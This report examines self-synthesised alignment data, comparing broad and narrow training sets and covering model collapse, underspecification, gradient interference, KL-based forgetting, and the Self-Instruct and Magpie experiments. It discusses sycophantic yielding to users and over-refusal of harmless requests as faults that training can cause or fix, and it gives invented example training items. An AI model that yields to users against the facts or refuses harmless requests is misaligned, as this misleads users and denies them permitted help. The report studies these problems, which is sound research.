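# Self-synthesised alignment data: broad expansion or a narrow fix

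## The two approaches and the terms needed to compare them

Alignment data is training material that shows a language model how to behave, such as sample conversations, pairs of answers with the better one marked, and written accounts of good conduct. People had to write it when developers first trained assistants on human judgements. Models now write a large share of it, and in some projects a model trains on data it wrote itself.

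A developer who finds a fault in a model's behaviour can use self-synthesised alignment data in two ways. *Broad expansion* adds synthetic data that covers many situations or general principles, most of them unlike the fault. A *narrow fix* trains the model on data built to correct that one behaviour. Both approaches carry two risks. *Drift* is unintended change in behaviour or ability outside the purpose of the training. *Overfitting* is improvement on cases that resemble the training data or the test, without the same improvement elsewhere.

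Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, defines synthetic data as any training data that comes at least partly from another AI model. This definition is very wide, so this report uses two narrower terms based on the data's source. *Self-synthesised data* comes from the model that will train on it or a closely related one, while *teacher-generated data* comes from a stronger, unrelated model. Either kind can be used for a broad expansion or a narrow fix.

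### How training shapes a model

The model is first pre-trained on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity to minimise for a text of T tokens as −Σ log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎). This sum shrinks as the model gives more probability to the token that came next in the text.

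*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Preference training starts from pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better. The developer can fit a second model, the reward model, that turns such labels into a score, or can adjust the language model straight from the pairs, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains the model on its own attempts, with a score that rewards the better ones. With a reward model r, the usual aim is to maximise

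E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y the model's response, and KL a measure of how far the output probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref. The weight β sets the price of moving. This term is a guard against drift, though only a partial one. The average runs over the training prompts, so nothing in the formula directly holds the model in place on prompts of another kind.

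The stages differ greatly in size. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 SFT examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RL on only about 10,000 prompts.

Much of the move to model-written data is due to price. Lambert estimates that a preference judgement costs $1 or more from a person, sometimes above $10, and less than $0.01 from a frontier model. At those prices, a hundred thousand comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model. The size and quality of human-annotated data are also a frequent bottleneck, according to Ji and colleagues. Real conversations are another possible source, but large public collections remain scarce, partly because of privacy.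 Methods such as Self-Instruct instead have a model write new tasks from a small set of handwritten ones.

A model can write the answers as well. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts a response, checks it against a written principle (for instance, whether the answer is truthful) and revises it. The last revision becomes training data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. A tired annotator makes scattered mistakes, but a model's odd tendency recurs across the whole dataset.

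### A user who disagrees

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to side with a user whatever the facts, is a common fault in language models. For example, a model may answer a factual question correctly and then abandon the answer as soon as the user objects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). After a model answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. Averaged over four question sets, Llama-3.2-3B switched to a wrong answer 73.6% of the time and Qwen3-8B 17.1%.

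Here are three invented items from a narrow correction set for this fault, and three from a broad set on honesty.

| Set | Prompt | Response to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The model has named Canberra as the capital of Australia. The user writes: "I don't think that's right." | "It is Canberra. Sydney is the larger city, but Parliament sits in Canberra." |
| Narrow | The model has given 17 × 6 as 102. The user writes: "I don't think that's right. I get 112." | "It is 102. Ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, and together they make 102." |
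| Narrow | The model has named Jupiter as the largest planet. The user writes: "I don't think that's right. Isn't it Saturn?" | "It is Jupiter. Saturn has the wide rings, but the planet itself is smaller." |
| Broad | A user has left a job to open a café and wants an opinion on the business plan. The plan omits rent. | Specific praise for the menu and the opening hours, then: "The plan leaves out rent, which could take the whole profit." |
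| Broad | A user wants an exact quotation, with page number, from an obscure novel. | "I can describe the scene, but I can't vouch for the exact words or the page." |
| Broad | A user wants a progress note for a client. Two of the software's tests still fail. | A note that reports the finished work and names both failing tests. |

No user in the broad items objects to a correct answer, so a developer who relies on them is betting that honesty about rent and page numbers will carry over to a conversation where a user does object, such as the one about Canberra. A developer who relies on the narrow set is betting that the model will learn when to stand firm, rather than to do so every time.

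### Volume, coverage, distance and quality

A dataset's breadth is separate from its size. A few hundred honesty items could be broad, while a hundred thousand objections to capital cities would still be narrow. Four properties of a dataset can vary independently.

The volume of a dataset can be measured in prompts or in tokens. By Lambert's figures, Tülu 3 has about 1 million prompts and 500 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has about a fifth more prompts (1.2 million) but about twenty times as many tokens (10 billion).

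*Coverage* is the range of situations a dataset represents. Repeating the Canberra item for every capital adds volume but almost no coverage. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also shows that volume and coverage differ, though it measures coverage inside the model, as the share of a list of safety-related features (directions in the model's internal activity) that the data activates. At equal budget, data written to target those features activated 99.74% of the list, while random synthesis on safety topics missed a substantial part. High coverage does not guarantee that the training works. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the artificial arithmetic errors included between 95% and 99% of the sampled errors that the models made on their own, but training on them failed to elicit self-correction.

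Distance from the fault measures how little the training situations resemble it. The Jupiter item is close and the café plan is far. Training on distant situations can be less effective. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that general stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour less than documents specifically about AI conduct in high-stakes settings. But a short distance may make very little difference. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) repaired models corrupted by training on harmful medical advice, and found that corrections on other medical questions worked about as well as corrections on the questions with the harmful answers.

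The fourth property is the quality of the responses, meaning whether they are accurate, well reasoned and in the tone the developer wants. If the first response in the table were changed to "It is Canberra, as any child knows", the other three properties would stay the same, but the response would teach the model to be contemptuous. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports an experiment of roughly this design. Its prompts came from public question sets, with a user's preference for a wrong answer added. In the self-synthesised version, the model being trained wrote the responses by answering the same questions without the added preference. The comparison version used older responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model.

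Even a large amount of training data close to a fault can do little to correct it. *BrokenMath* (2025) drew its training set from a pool of 13,000 mathematical problems, and 90% of the set targeted sycophancy about false premises. The other 10% were valid problems, included to keep the model from rejecting legitimate questions. General examples that protect a model's other behaviour in this way are called *replay data*. Training reduced the sycophancy rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

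### What can go wrong with the fix

In every narrow item in the table, the model was right and the user was wrong. The developer wants the model to learn the rule "keep a correct answer unless the user gives a reason to change it", but the rule "repeat the first answer whenever the user objects" fits all three items equally well. A model that learns the second rule will also repeat its mistakes when the user supplies a sound correction.

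Ma and colleagues observed this kind of drift, in which a model loses an ability. They took questions from four public datasets and built preference pairs from each model's own behaviour before training, so the model was a source of its own training data. In one set of pairs, the preferred response kept a correct answer under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, DPO with these pairs cut unsupported yielding in Llama-3.1-8B by 32.9 percentage points. It also cut the rate at which the model corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on whether the evidence came as a reference note or as the user's own claim. SFT on the preferred responses produced the same kind of trade-off.

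On a dataset of questions about obscure entities, however, the same treatment cut yielding by 41.9 points and improved correction by about 10. With added pairs in which the model should accept evidence, yielding on the fact-checking data fell by 26.4 points with no loss of correction. But the combined training still left some trade-offs across the four models. The pairs meant to reduce yielding can evidently increase it in a model that already seldom yields, as they did in Qwen3-8B on all four datasets.

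A second form of drift is *over-refusal*, which means declining or hedging on harmless requests. The broad set is more likely to cause it. After training on thousands of items like the one about the obscure novel, a model might decline to quote the first line of *Hamlet*.

The model's style and values can also change. All three narrow responses open with a flat "It is", and the model could start doing this in conversations where nobody has objected to anything. If training on the café item and similar items rewards criticism often enough, the model may also come to rank candour above kindness, and list the weak points of a eulogy that a user only wanted proofread.

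The simplest kind of overfitting is to wording. The narrow items all contain "I don't think that's right", so a model trained on them might hold firm against that sentence but give way to "My professor marked this wrong". *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier fixes whose performance fell under minor changes to the prompt. Wording has a large effect even without any fix. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) ranks eleven frontier models by how readily they changed their answers in about 760,000 controlled replays. The ranking for user lines that asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to the ranking for lines that only challenged the model.

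A model can also overfit to a surface cue, a feature that happens to accompany the right response in the training data. In the narrow set, the objection is one such cue because it always precedes a repeated answer. Short factual questions are another, and a model that learned from them might still give way in a long discussion of a contract. One badly learned rule can therefore create both risks, leaving the fault in place where the cue is missing and causing drift where the cue appears without the fault.

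Overfitting to the test can happen even when the training items have no flaws. A developer who tests thirty versions of the correction set on the same 200 questions and keeps the one with the highest score has selected partly for luck on those questions.

### Measurements that separate the cases

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right at first. A user then objects to the 600 correct answers without evidence and supplies a sound reference to correct the 400 wrong ones. Before the fix, the model abandons 420 of its correct answers and corrects 240 of its wrong ones. After the fix, it still gets the same 600 right at first, but abandons 60 of them and corrects 40 of the wrong ones.

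The *target failure rate*, the share of correct answers abandoned, has fallen from 70% to 10%. The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases in which the model resists anyway, here by rejecting a valid correction, has risen from 40% to 90%. A single count of changed answers would fall from 660 to 100 and look like a large improvement. Huang and Zhang object to a single flip rate because it counts corrections and capitulations alike. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts them separately, as "progressive" and "regressive" sycophancy, and its test wordings range from simple disagreement to a claim of expertise and a cited journal article. For over-refusal, the corresponding check is the rate of refusals and hedges on ordinary requests.

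Capability scores can show losses unrelated to how a model handles objections. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* measures sycophancy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with a user's suggested answer inserted, and measures accuracy on the unmodified exam. In the fact-checking experiment by Ma and colleagues, yielding fell, but first-answer accuracy also fell by 7.1 points, a loss that the yielding rate alone would not have shown.

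All of these numbers must be measured on a *held-out evaluation*, a test not used to train the model or choose the training method. New questions in the same format as the training examples can reveal memorised answers, but not whether a fix depends on one phrase. Detecting that requires an *out-of-distribution* test, one that differs in kind from the training examples, with other wordings, other subjects or longer conversations.

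The format of the reply also belongs on that list. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without content lead models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such a challenge can lead a model to correct a wrong answer if it can reason before it replies. A developer who tests only one-line replies could therefore train away the model's useful habit of checking its answers without seeing any score drop.

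## What theory predicts about drift and overfitting

A held-out test can reveal drift or overfitting only after training, but theory gives three reasons to expect them in advance. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output loses variety, many different rules can fit a small dataset, and training that improves one behaviour changes parameters that other behaviours rely on. The mathematics is exact in small cases but hard to extend to large language models.

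### Training repeatedly on a model's own output

The simplest useful model is a normal distribution (a bell curve), which has only a mean μ and a variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. The mean might stand for the typical length of an answer, and the variance for how much the lengths differ. In each round the current model produces n samples, and a new model takes its mean and variance from them. Under maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the samples most probable, the new variance is

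σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the samples. This comes out slightly too small on average, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Splitting the sum shows by how much:

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has expected value nσ². The mean of n samples has variance σ²/n, so the second term has expected value σ². The difference is (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². Every round applies the same factor, so after t rounds

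E[σ²ₜ] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ²₀

With n = 100 samples a round, each round removes on average 1% of the remaining variance, so after t = 100 rounds about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left. With 10,000 samples a round, 99% would remain.

A common correction divides by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the model still collapses, with its variance tending to zero with probability one. This happens because the random errors multiply. A variance that grows by 50% in one round and shrinks by 50% in the next ends at 75% of its starting value, even though the two factors, 1.5 and 0.5, average 1. The average over many runs stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few runs while shrinking in most.

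The collapse is slow, taking a number of rounds roughly proportional to n. For n = 100, Suresh and colleagues' bound guarantees only that after about 2,100 rounds the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a tenth of its original value. They also analyse a model that simply reproduces word frequencies. A word that occurs λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For a word that occurs five times, that probability is at least 99% after one round and at least 39% after ten. In alignment data, a frank admission of error could be one such rare item.

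Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process *model collapse*. A model first loses the tails of the distribution, which are its rare outputs. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied. Limited sampling is the main cause, but a model too simple for its data, or a training procedure that misses the best fit, can add to the error.

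Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. The model then generated a continuation for each block of 64 tokens, and the next generation was trained on those continuations. The prompts were therefore written by people, and the responses were generated by a close relative of the model being trained. Training on the real text lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. Over nine generations without the original text, they report that perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, it worsened only slightly.

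### Replacing the data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that such studies mostly discard old data at every round, whereas real training collections tend to grow. They compared the two cases with a linear model that predicts a number from d input features. Each round has T examples with noise variance σ². The fitted model generates new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model trains on those.

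If the new labels replace the old ones, the expected error after t rounds is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × t

If the new data joins everything that came before, the error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

When data accumulate, round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise contributes 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. With 10 features, 111 examples a round and a noise variance of 1, the error after 100 rounds is 10 if each round's data replace the previous round's, and 0.16 if the data accumulate.

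The proof assumes a linear relation, independent noise, uncorrelated features and more examples than features. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on short children's stories. Test loss rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. The larger dataset explained only part of the difference, because loss still rose, though more slowly, when they discarded the old stories and generated enough new ones to match the accumulated size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping the original data protected the later models even though it was not human-written. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates faces. Its error rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

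Using more synthetic data each round can also help on its own. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to the new randomness that each round introduces and shows that suitably increasing the sample size prevents the error from exploding. In the bell-curve example, starting with 100 samples and doubling that number each round would preserve about 98% of the expected variance indefinitely.

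*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of a stricter claim, "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This need not contradict the result for accumulation, because error can stay below a fixed ceiling over endless rounds and still stop falling as a developer adds data. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that the share of real data falls towards zero under accumulation, so keeping that share constant is sufficient for avoiding collapse, but not necessary.

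### Why checking changes the result

All of these loops copy the model's output without checking it. A check adds information that the samples alone do not contain. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right. If a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the answers it keeps are right. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, that share stays at 60%, however many answers it discards.

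In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on ten million unchecked synthetic examples, 50 times as many as the generator's own training set, performed worse than the generator. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows, in a simpler statistical model, that filtering brings quick gains but the checker limits further improvement, because repeated rounds converge on the information built into the checker, including its biases.

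For alignment data, the outside information can come from a person, an answer key or a written principle. In consistency training, it comes from the developer's assumption that an answer should not depend on how the user frames the question. If the model judges its own answers, it improves only to the extent that it judges better than it writes. For example, a model that classifies flattery as kindness would approve its own flattering answers.

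Alignment datasets also usually involve one or a few rounds of generation. In the formula above, one round with 10,000 samples reduces the variance by 0.01%. The model keeps its pre-trained weights, so it does not have to relearn language from its own honesty examples. Model collapse is therefore a weak objection to a single round of self-synthesised data. The objection is stronger if each release of a model trains on the previous release's answers and nobody keeps the original data.

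Even so, one round can narrow a model considerably if the samples don't follow the model's own distribution. At a low sampling temperature, a model favours its likelier outputs more. For a bell curve, a temperature of 0.5 halves the variance in one round, which would take about 69 rounds of ordinary sampling with n = 100. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that replacing the old data each round damaged models faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

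The bell curve can lose only its width, so it can't show which behaviours a language model would lose first, or whether their loss would matter to a developer. Shumailov and colleagues also note that their theorems mostly concern an infinite number of generations, while their experiments cover only a few.

### A small set fits several rules

A model can still learn the wrong rule from a dataset without any of these defects, such as the narrow set in the previous section. The table compares three rules a model could learn from that set.

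| First answer | User offers | In the narrow set? | "Never concede" | "Concede to evidence" | "Concede when wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A bare objection | Yes | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Right | Misleading evidence | No | Keep | Concede | Keep |
| Wrong | A bare objection | No | Keep | Keep | Concede |
| Wrong | Sound evidence | No | Keep | Concede | Concede |

All three rules fit the training data perfectly. With four situations and two possible actions in each, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The narrow set determines the action in only one situation, so eight rules fit it perfectly. Adding a hundred thousand more examples about capital cities would leave the same eight. Adding a few examples in which the model was wrong and the user supplied a sound reference would cut the number to four and rule out "never concede".

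*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of problem *underspecification*. New questions of the same type are a poor test because they fall in the first row of the table, where the rules agree.

A broad dataset is not necessarily safer. The broad items in the previous section contain no objections, so they fit all sixteen rules. Real conversations differ in many more ways. Five yes-or-no features give 32 kinds of situation, and a dataset that covers ten of them still fits 2²², or about 4 million, rules. Coverage helps most when it distinguishes between the rules a model is likely to learn.

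Which of these rules a model will learn depends on the training process and the starting model, so counting the rules cannot settle it. "Never concede" ignores both the evidence and the truth of the first answer, so a process that favours simple rules might well produce it. A similar preference for general solutions is one proposed explanation of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. But a pre-trained model may already accept good evidence, and the narrow set does not directly train it to stop. Ma and colleagues got both outcomes from the same treatment, on different sets of questions. Since underspecification allows either result, it is a poor basis for predicting the other rows of the table, and those rows are worth testing.

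### How one lesson interferes with another

Training on a narrow set can change a model's behaviour in situations the set does not contain, because the model uses the same parameters there. For a small training step, the size of this effect follows from two gradients. The gradient of a loss gives, for each parameter, how quickly the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

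Let θ be the parameters, g_fix the gradient of the loss on the fix, g_other the gradient of the loss on some other task, and η the step size. One training step on the fix changes θ to θ − η g_fix. To first order, meaning that terms in η² and beyond are left out, the other loss becomes

L_other(θ − η g_fix) ≈ L_other(θ) − η (g_fix · g_other)

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the product is positive, the fix also helps the other task, and if it is negative, the fix raises the other task's loss.

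Consider a toy model with two parameters. Parameter a is how firmly the model holds to its answer whatever the user offers, and b is the extra firmness it shows when the user offers no evidence. Its firmness is a + b against a bare objection, where the developer wants 1, and a against sound evidence, where the developer wants 0. The losses are

L_fix = ½(a + b − 1)² and L_other = ½a²

At a = 0.2 and b = 0, the gradients are g_fix = (−0.8, −0.8) and g_other = (0.2, 0), and their dot product is −0.16. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that the other loss will rise by 0.016. The step takes the parameters to a = 0.28 and b = 0.08, and the loss actually rises by 0.0192, from 0.02 to 0.0392. The first-order formula omits the remaining 0.0032.

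Further training on the fix raises a and b by equal amounts until a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. The model then handles bare objections perfectly, but its firmness against sound evidence has tripled. Training on the fix alone never reaches the harmless solution at a = 0 and b = 1.

The same product describes overfitting. Suppose the user says "My professor marked this wrong", the model's firmness in this situation is a + b/2, and the developer wants it to be 1. The gradient is (−0.8, −0.4) and its product with g_fix is +0.96, so the first step of the fix helps here too. If firmness here had depended only on a third parameter, the product would have been zero and the fix would not have affected it. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) treats learning from a sequence of examples as a trade-off between transfer, where the product is positive,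 and interference, where it is negative. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) uses the sign of the product in the same way.

Replay data adds the other task's gradient to the step. In the toy model, replay at equal weight lowers the predicted harm of the first step only from 0.016 to 0.012, because the other task's loss is still small and so is its gradient. As a rises, that gradient grows and opposes the increase more strongly, and joint training can reach the harmless solution. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a more direct method, which stores gradients from earlier tasks and removes from each new step the part that overlaps with them. In the toy model, only b would then change, and the model would reach a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 with no added harm. Both methods protect only the tasks that the developer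 thought to include.

On a broad dataset, each training step follows the average of the gradients from many situations. The parts of the gradients specific to one situation partly cancel, while the parts common to all of them add up. Those common parts may push the model towards honesty, as the developer wants, but they may also push it towards a mannerism of the model that wrote the data.

The formula holds for one small step, but fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change after each one. The formula is also least informative about skills a model has already mastered. If the toy model had started at a = 0, the gradient of the other loss would have been zero and the formula would have predicted no harm, yet the first step would still have raised a to 0.1. Nobody can list every task a large model might forget, let alone compute all their gradients.

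### KL divergence and forgetting

A more practical predictor would need data from the new task only. The leading candidate is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure behind the penalty in the RL formula of the previous section. For an original model π₀ and a fine-tuned model π, the *forward* KL on a prompt is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

where the sum runs over the possible responses y. If the original model kept its answer half the time and the new one keeps it 90% of the time, the forward KL is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). At 99% it is 1.61. The sum weights each response by how often the original model gave it, so it grows quickly when training nearly eliminates something that used to be common. The RL penalty has the two models the other way round, and this *reverse* KL gives 0.37 for the first example.

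Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with RL on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with prompts from public datasets. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For SFT, teacher models wrote the mathematical solutions (DeepSeek R1) and the chemistry answers (GPT-4o). In RL, the model learned from its own attempts, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially.

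To find out why, they built a small image task in which many solutions are equally good. A network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost. One SFT set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another spread the labels over two even and two odd digits. The network learned the task from either set but forgot different amounts, and forward KL on the digit task accounted for the difference.

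A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, so the choice of training responses mattered more than the algorithm.

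This favours self-synthesised data. On the chemistry task, a method that sampled from the model during training and trained only on its correct answers behaved like full RL, whereas a method that learned from both good and bad answers by other models behaved like SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that discarding a model's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model in reverse KL. The distance is −log p, where p is the probability that the model was initially right, so it is 0.51 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 4.6 for one that is right 1% of the time. Correcting a deeply ingrained fault therefore requires a large shift in the model's distribution, even with the best possible data. They also prove that RL converges on the closest solution, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

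They also found a link between KL changes and interference. In the image task, the training steps with the largest KL changes tended to point in the direction that increased the loss on clothing. This remains unexplained.

Later work has weakened the claim. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with RL, and with SFT on responses from an RL run. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. It estimated KL from just 100 examples, which may explain some of the scatter. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that the survival of a model's circuits, the components that carry out a particular computation, may help explain forgetting that KL alone does not.

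The effect of model size is also unsettled. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on mathematics, safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, but fell less in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off under SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but leave open what happens in frontier models.

The most serious challenge concerns which data to measure KL on. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting in terms of KL on the *old* task, and argues that keeping KL low on the new task protects the old one only if the two kinds of data are similar. This fits a result on image tasks in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), where a standard KL penalty had only a modest effect.

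A fair comparison of drift from broad and narrow data needs to measure KL on a common set of prompts from outside both datasets. Shenfeld and colleagues kept the prompts the same within each task and varied the responses and the training method. But a narrow fix and a broad expansion have different prompts, so comparing a low KL on a few hundred factual disputes with a higher KL on thousands of varied conversations does not show which model has drifted further.

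## Experiments with large self-generated instruction sets

The experiments in this section ran for only a round or two, and most of them filtered what the model wrote, whereas the loops in the previous section copied a model's output for many rounds without checking it. The first experiments covered here generated *instruction data*, which pairs prompts of many kinds with responses. This is a plain case of broad expansion, because the developers were not trying to correct any particular fault. GPT-3 and Llama 3, which wrote the best-known sets, are now several generations old, and their scores are out of date. The comparisons within each experiment are still useful because they separate the effects of prompts, responses, volume and filtering.

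### From 175 tasks to 52,000 instructions

Before any instruction training, GPT-3 usually met a request with irrelevant or repetitive text and did not know when to stop. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used the model to write its own instruction data in a loop:

1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. GPT-3 reads eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and writes new ones.
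3. GPT-3 sorts the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a short list of possible answers, and all others.
4. For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input and then the response. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to fit it.
5. A filter discards poor or repetitive items, and the rest join the pool.

Step 4 reverses the order for classification tasks because GPT-3 otherwise tended to write inputs that shared the same answer. When prompted to write sentences for a grammar check, for example, it mostly produced grammatical ones. A model trained on those sentences could have learned to label every sentence grammatical.

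The filter in step 5 rejects a new instruction if its ROUGE-L similarity to any existing one is 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "Name the capital of France" and "Name the capital of Chad" share four of their five words, which gives 0.8, so the filter would reject whichever came second. "Which city houses the French government?" scores about 0.18 against "Name the capital of France", so it would pass even though the answer is the same. The filter therefore limits repeated wording and increases coverage only indirectly.

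The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-and-response pairs, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Apart from the seed tasks, GPT-3 had written both the prompts and the responses itself, so the data was self-synthesised in the strictest sense.

On 119 unseen language tasks, training raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score, which compares its output with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 could hardly produce an answer at all, so much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like. In a human evaluation on 252 newly written everyday tasks, the trained model came within 5 percentage points of that version of InstructGPT.

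The data contained many errors. One of the researchers checked 200 random items and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable. In 54% of items, every part was valid. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty items still helped because most had the right format or were partly correct.

They then kept the self-synthesised prompts and had a newer InstructGPT model, acting as a teacher, rewrite all the responses. GPT-3 trained on this version did 10% better in the human evaluation. Since only the responses had changed, the whole improvement came from their quality.

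Alpaca, a later set of 52,000 examples, used the Self-Instruct loop for its prompts but took its responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). That paper changed the loop to improve coverage. The model receives a topic and an instruction type and writes matching prompts, including adversarial ones, so variety depends less on chance.

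In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a lightly trained LLaMA model read human-written web documents, wrote an instruction that each could answer, and selected the best pairs for its own training. After two rounds, it scored higher on the Alpaca leaderboard than every other LLaMA-based model that had not learned from a stronger model's output. Because people had written the responses, the model could not introduce its own mistakes into them, though it could still select poor ones.

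### Queries from an empty prompt

Self-Instruct's prompts depend heavily on the 175 seeds. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) needs no seeds. A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, with one marker opening the user's turn and another opening the assistant's. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only the text up to the point where a user's message would begin. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so it wrote a plausible user message. The researchers then put that message into the normal format and recorded the model's answer.

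The method works even on models that were not trained to predict users' messages during alignment. Xu and colleagues suspect that these models still implicitly memorised the instructions in their alignment data, but do not establish this.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 3 million query-answer pairs, the "Air" set, and the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated 1 million, the "Pro" set. Both models sampled queries at temperatures of 1.0 to 1.25 for variety, and chose the most likely token at each step of the answers. Computing cost about $0.12 per thousand pairs for Air and $1.10 for Pro.

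The filters kept 300,000 pairs from each set. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own ratings of the queries, removed near-duplicates, and dropped responses that a reward model scored low. They then selected the pairs with the longest responses from those that remained.

Xu and colleagues then trained the Llama-3-8B base model, from which Meta had made Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Air data therefore came from a closely related model and counts as self-synthesised. The Pro data is a borderline case, because its generator was stronger but belonged to the same family.

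| Training of Llama-3-8B | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct loop, rerun with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 | – |
| Magpie Air, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 52.2 |
| Magpie Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
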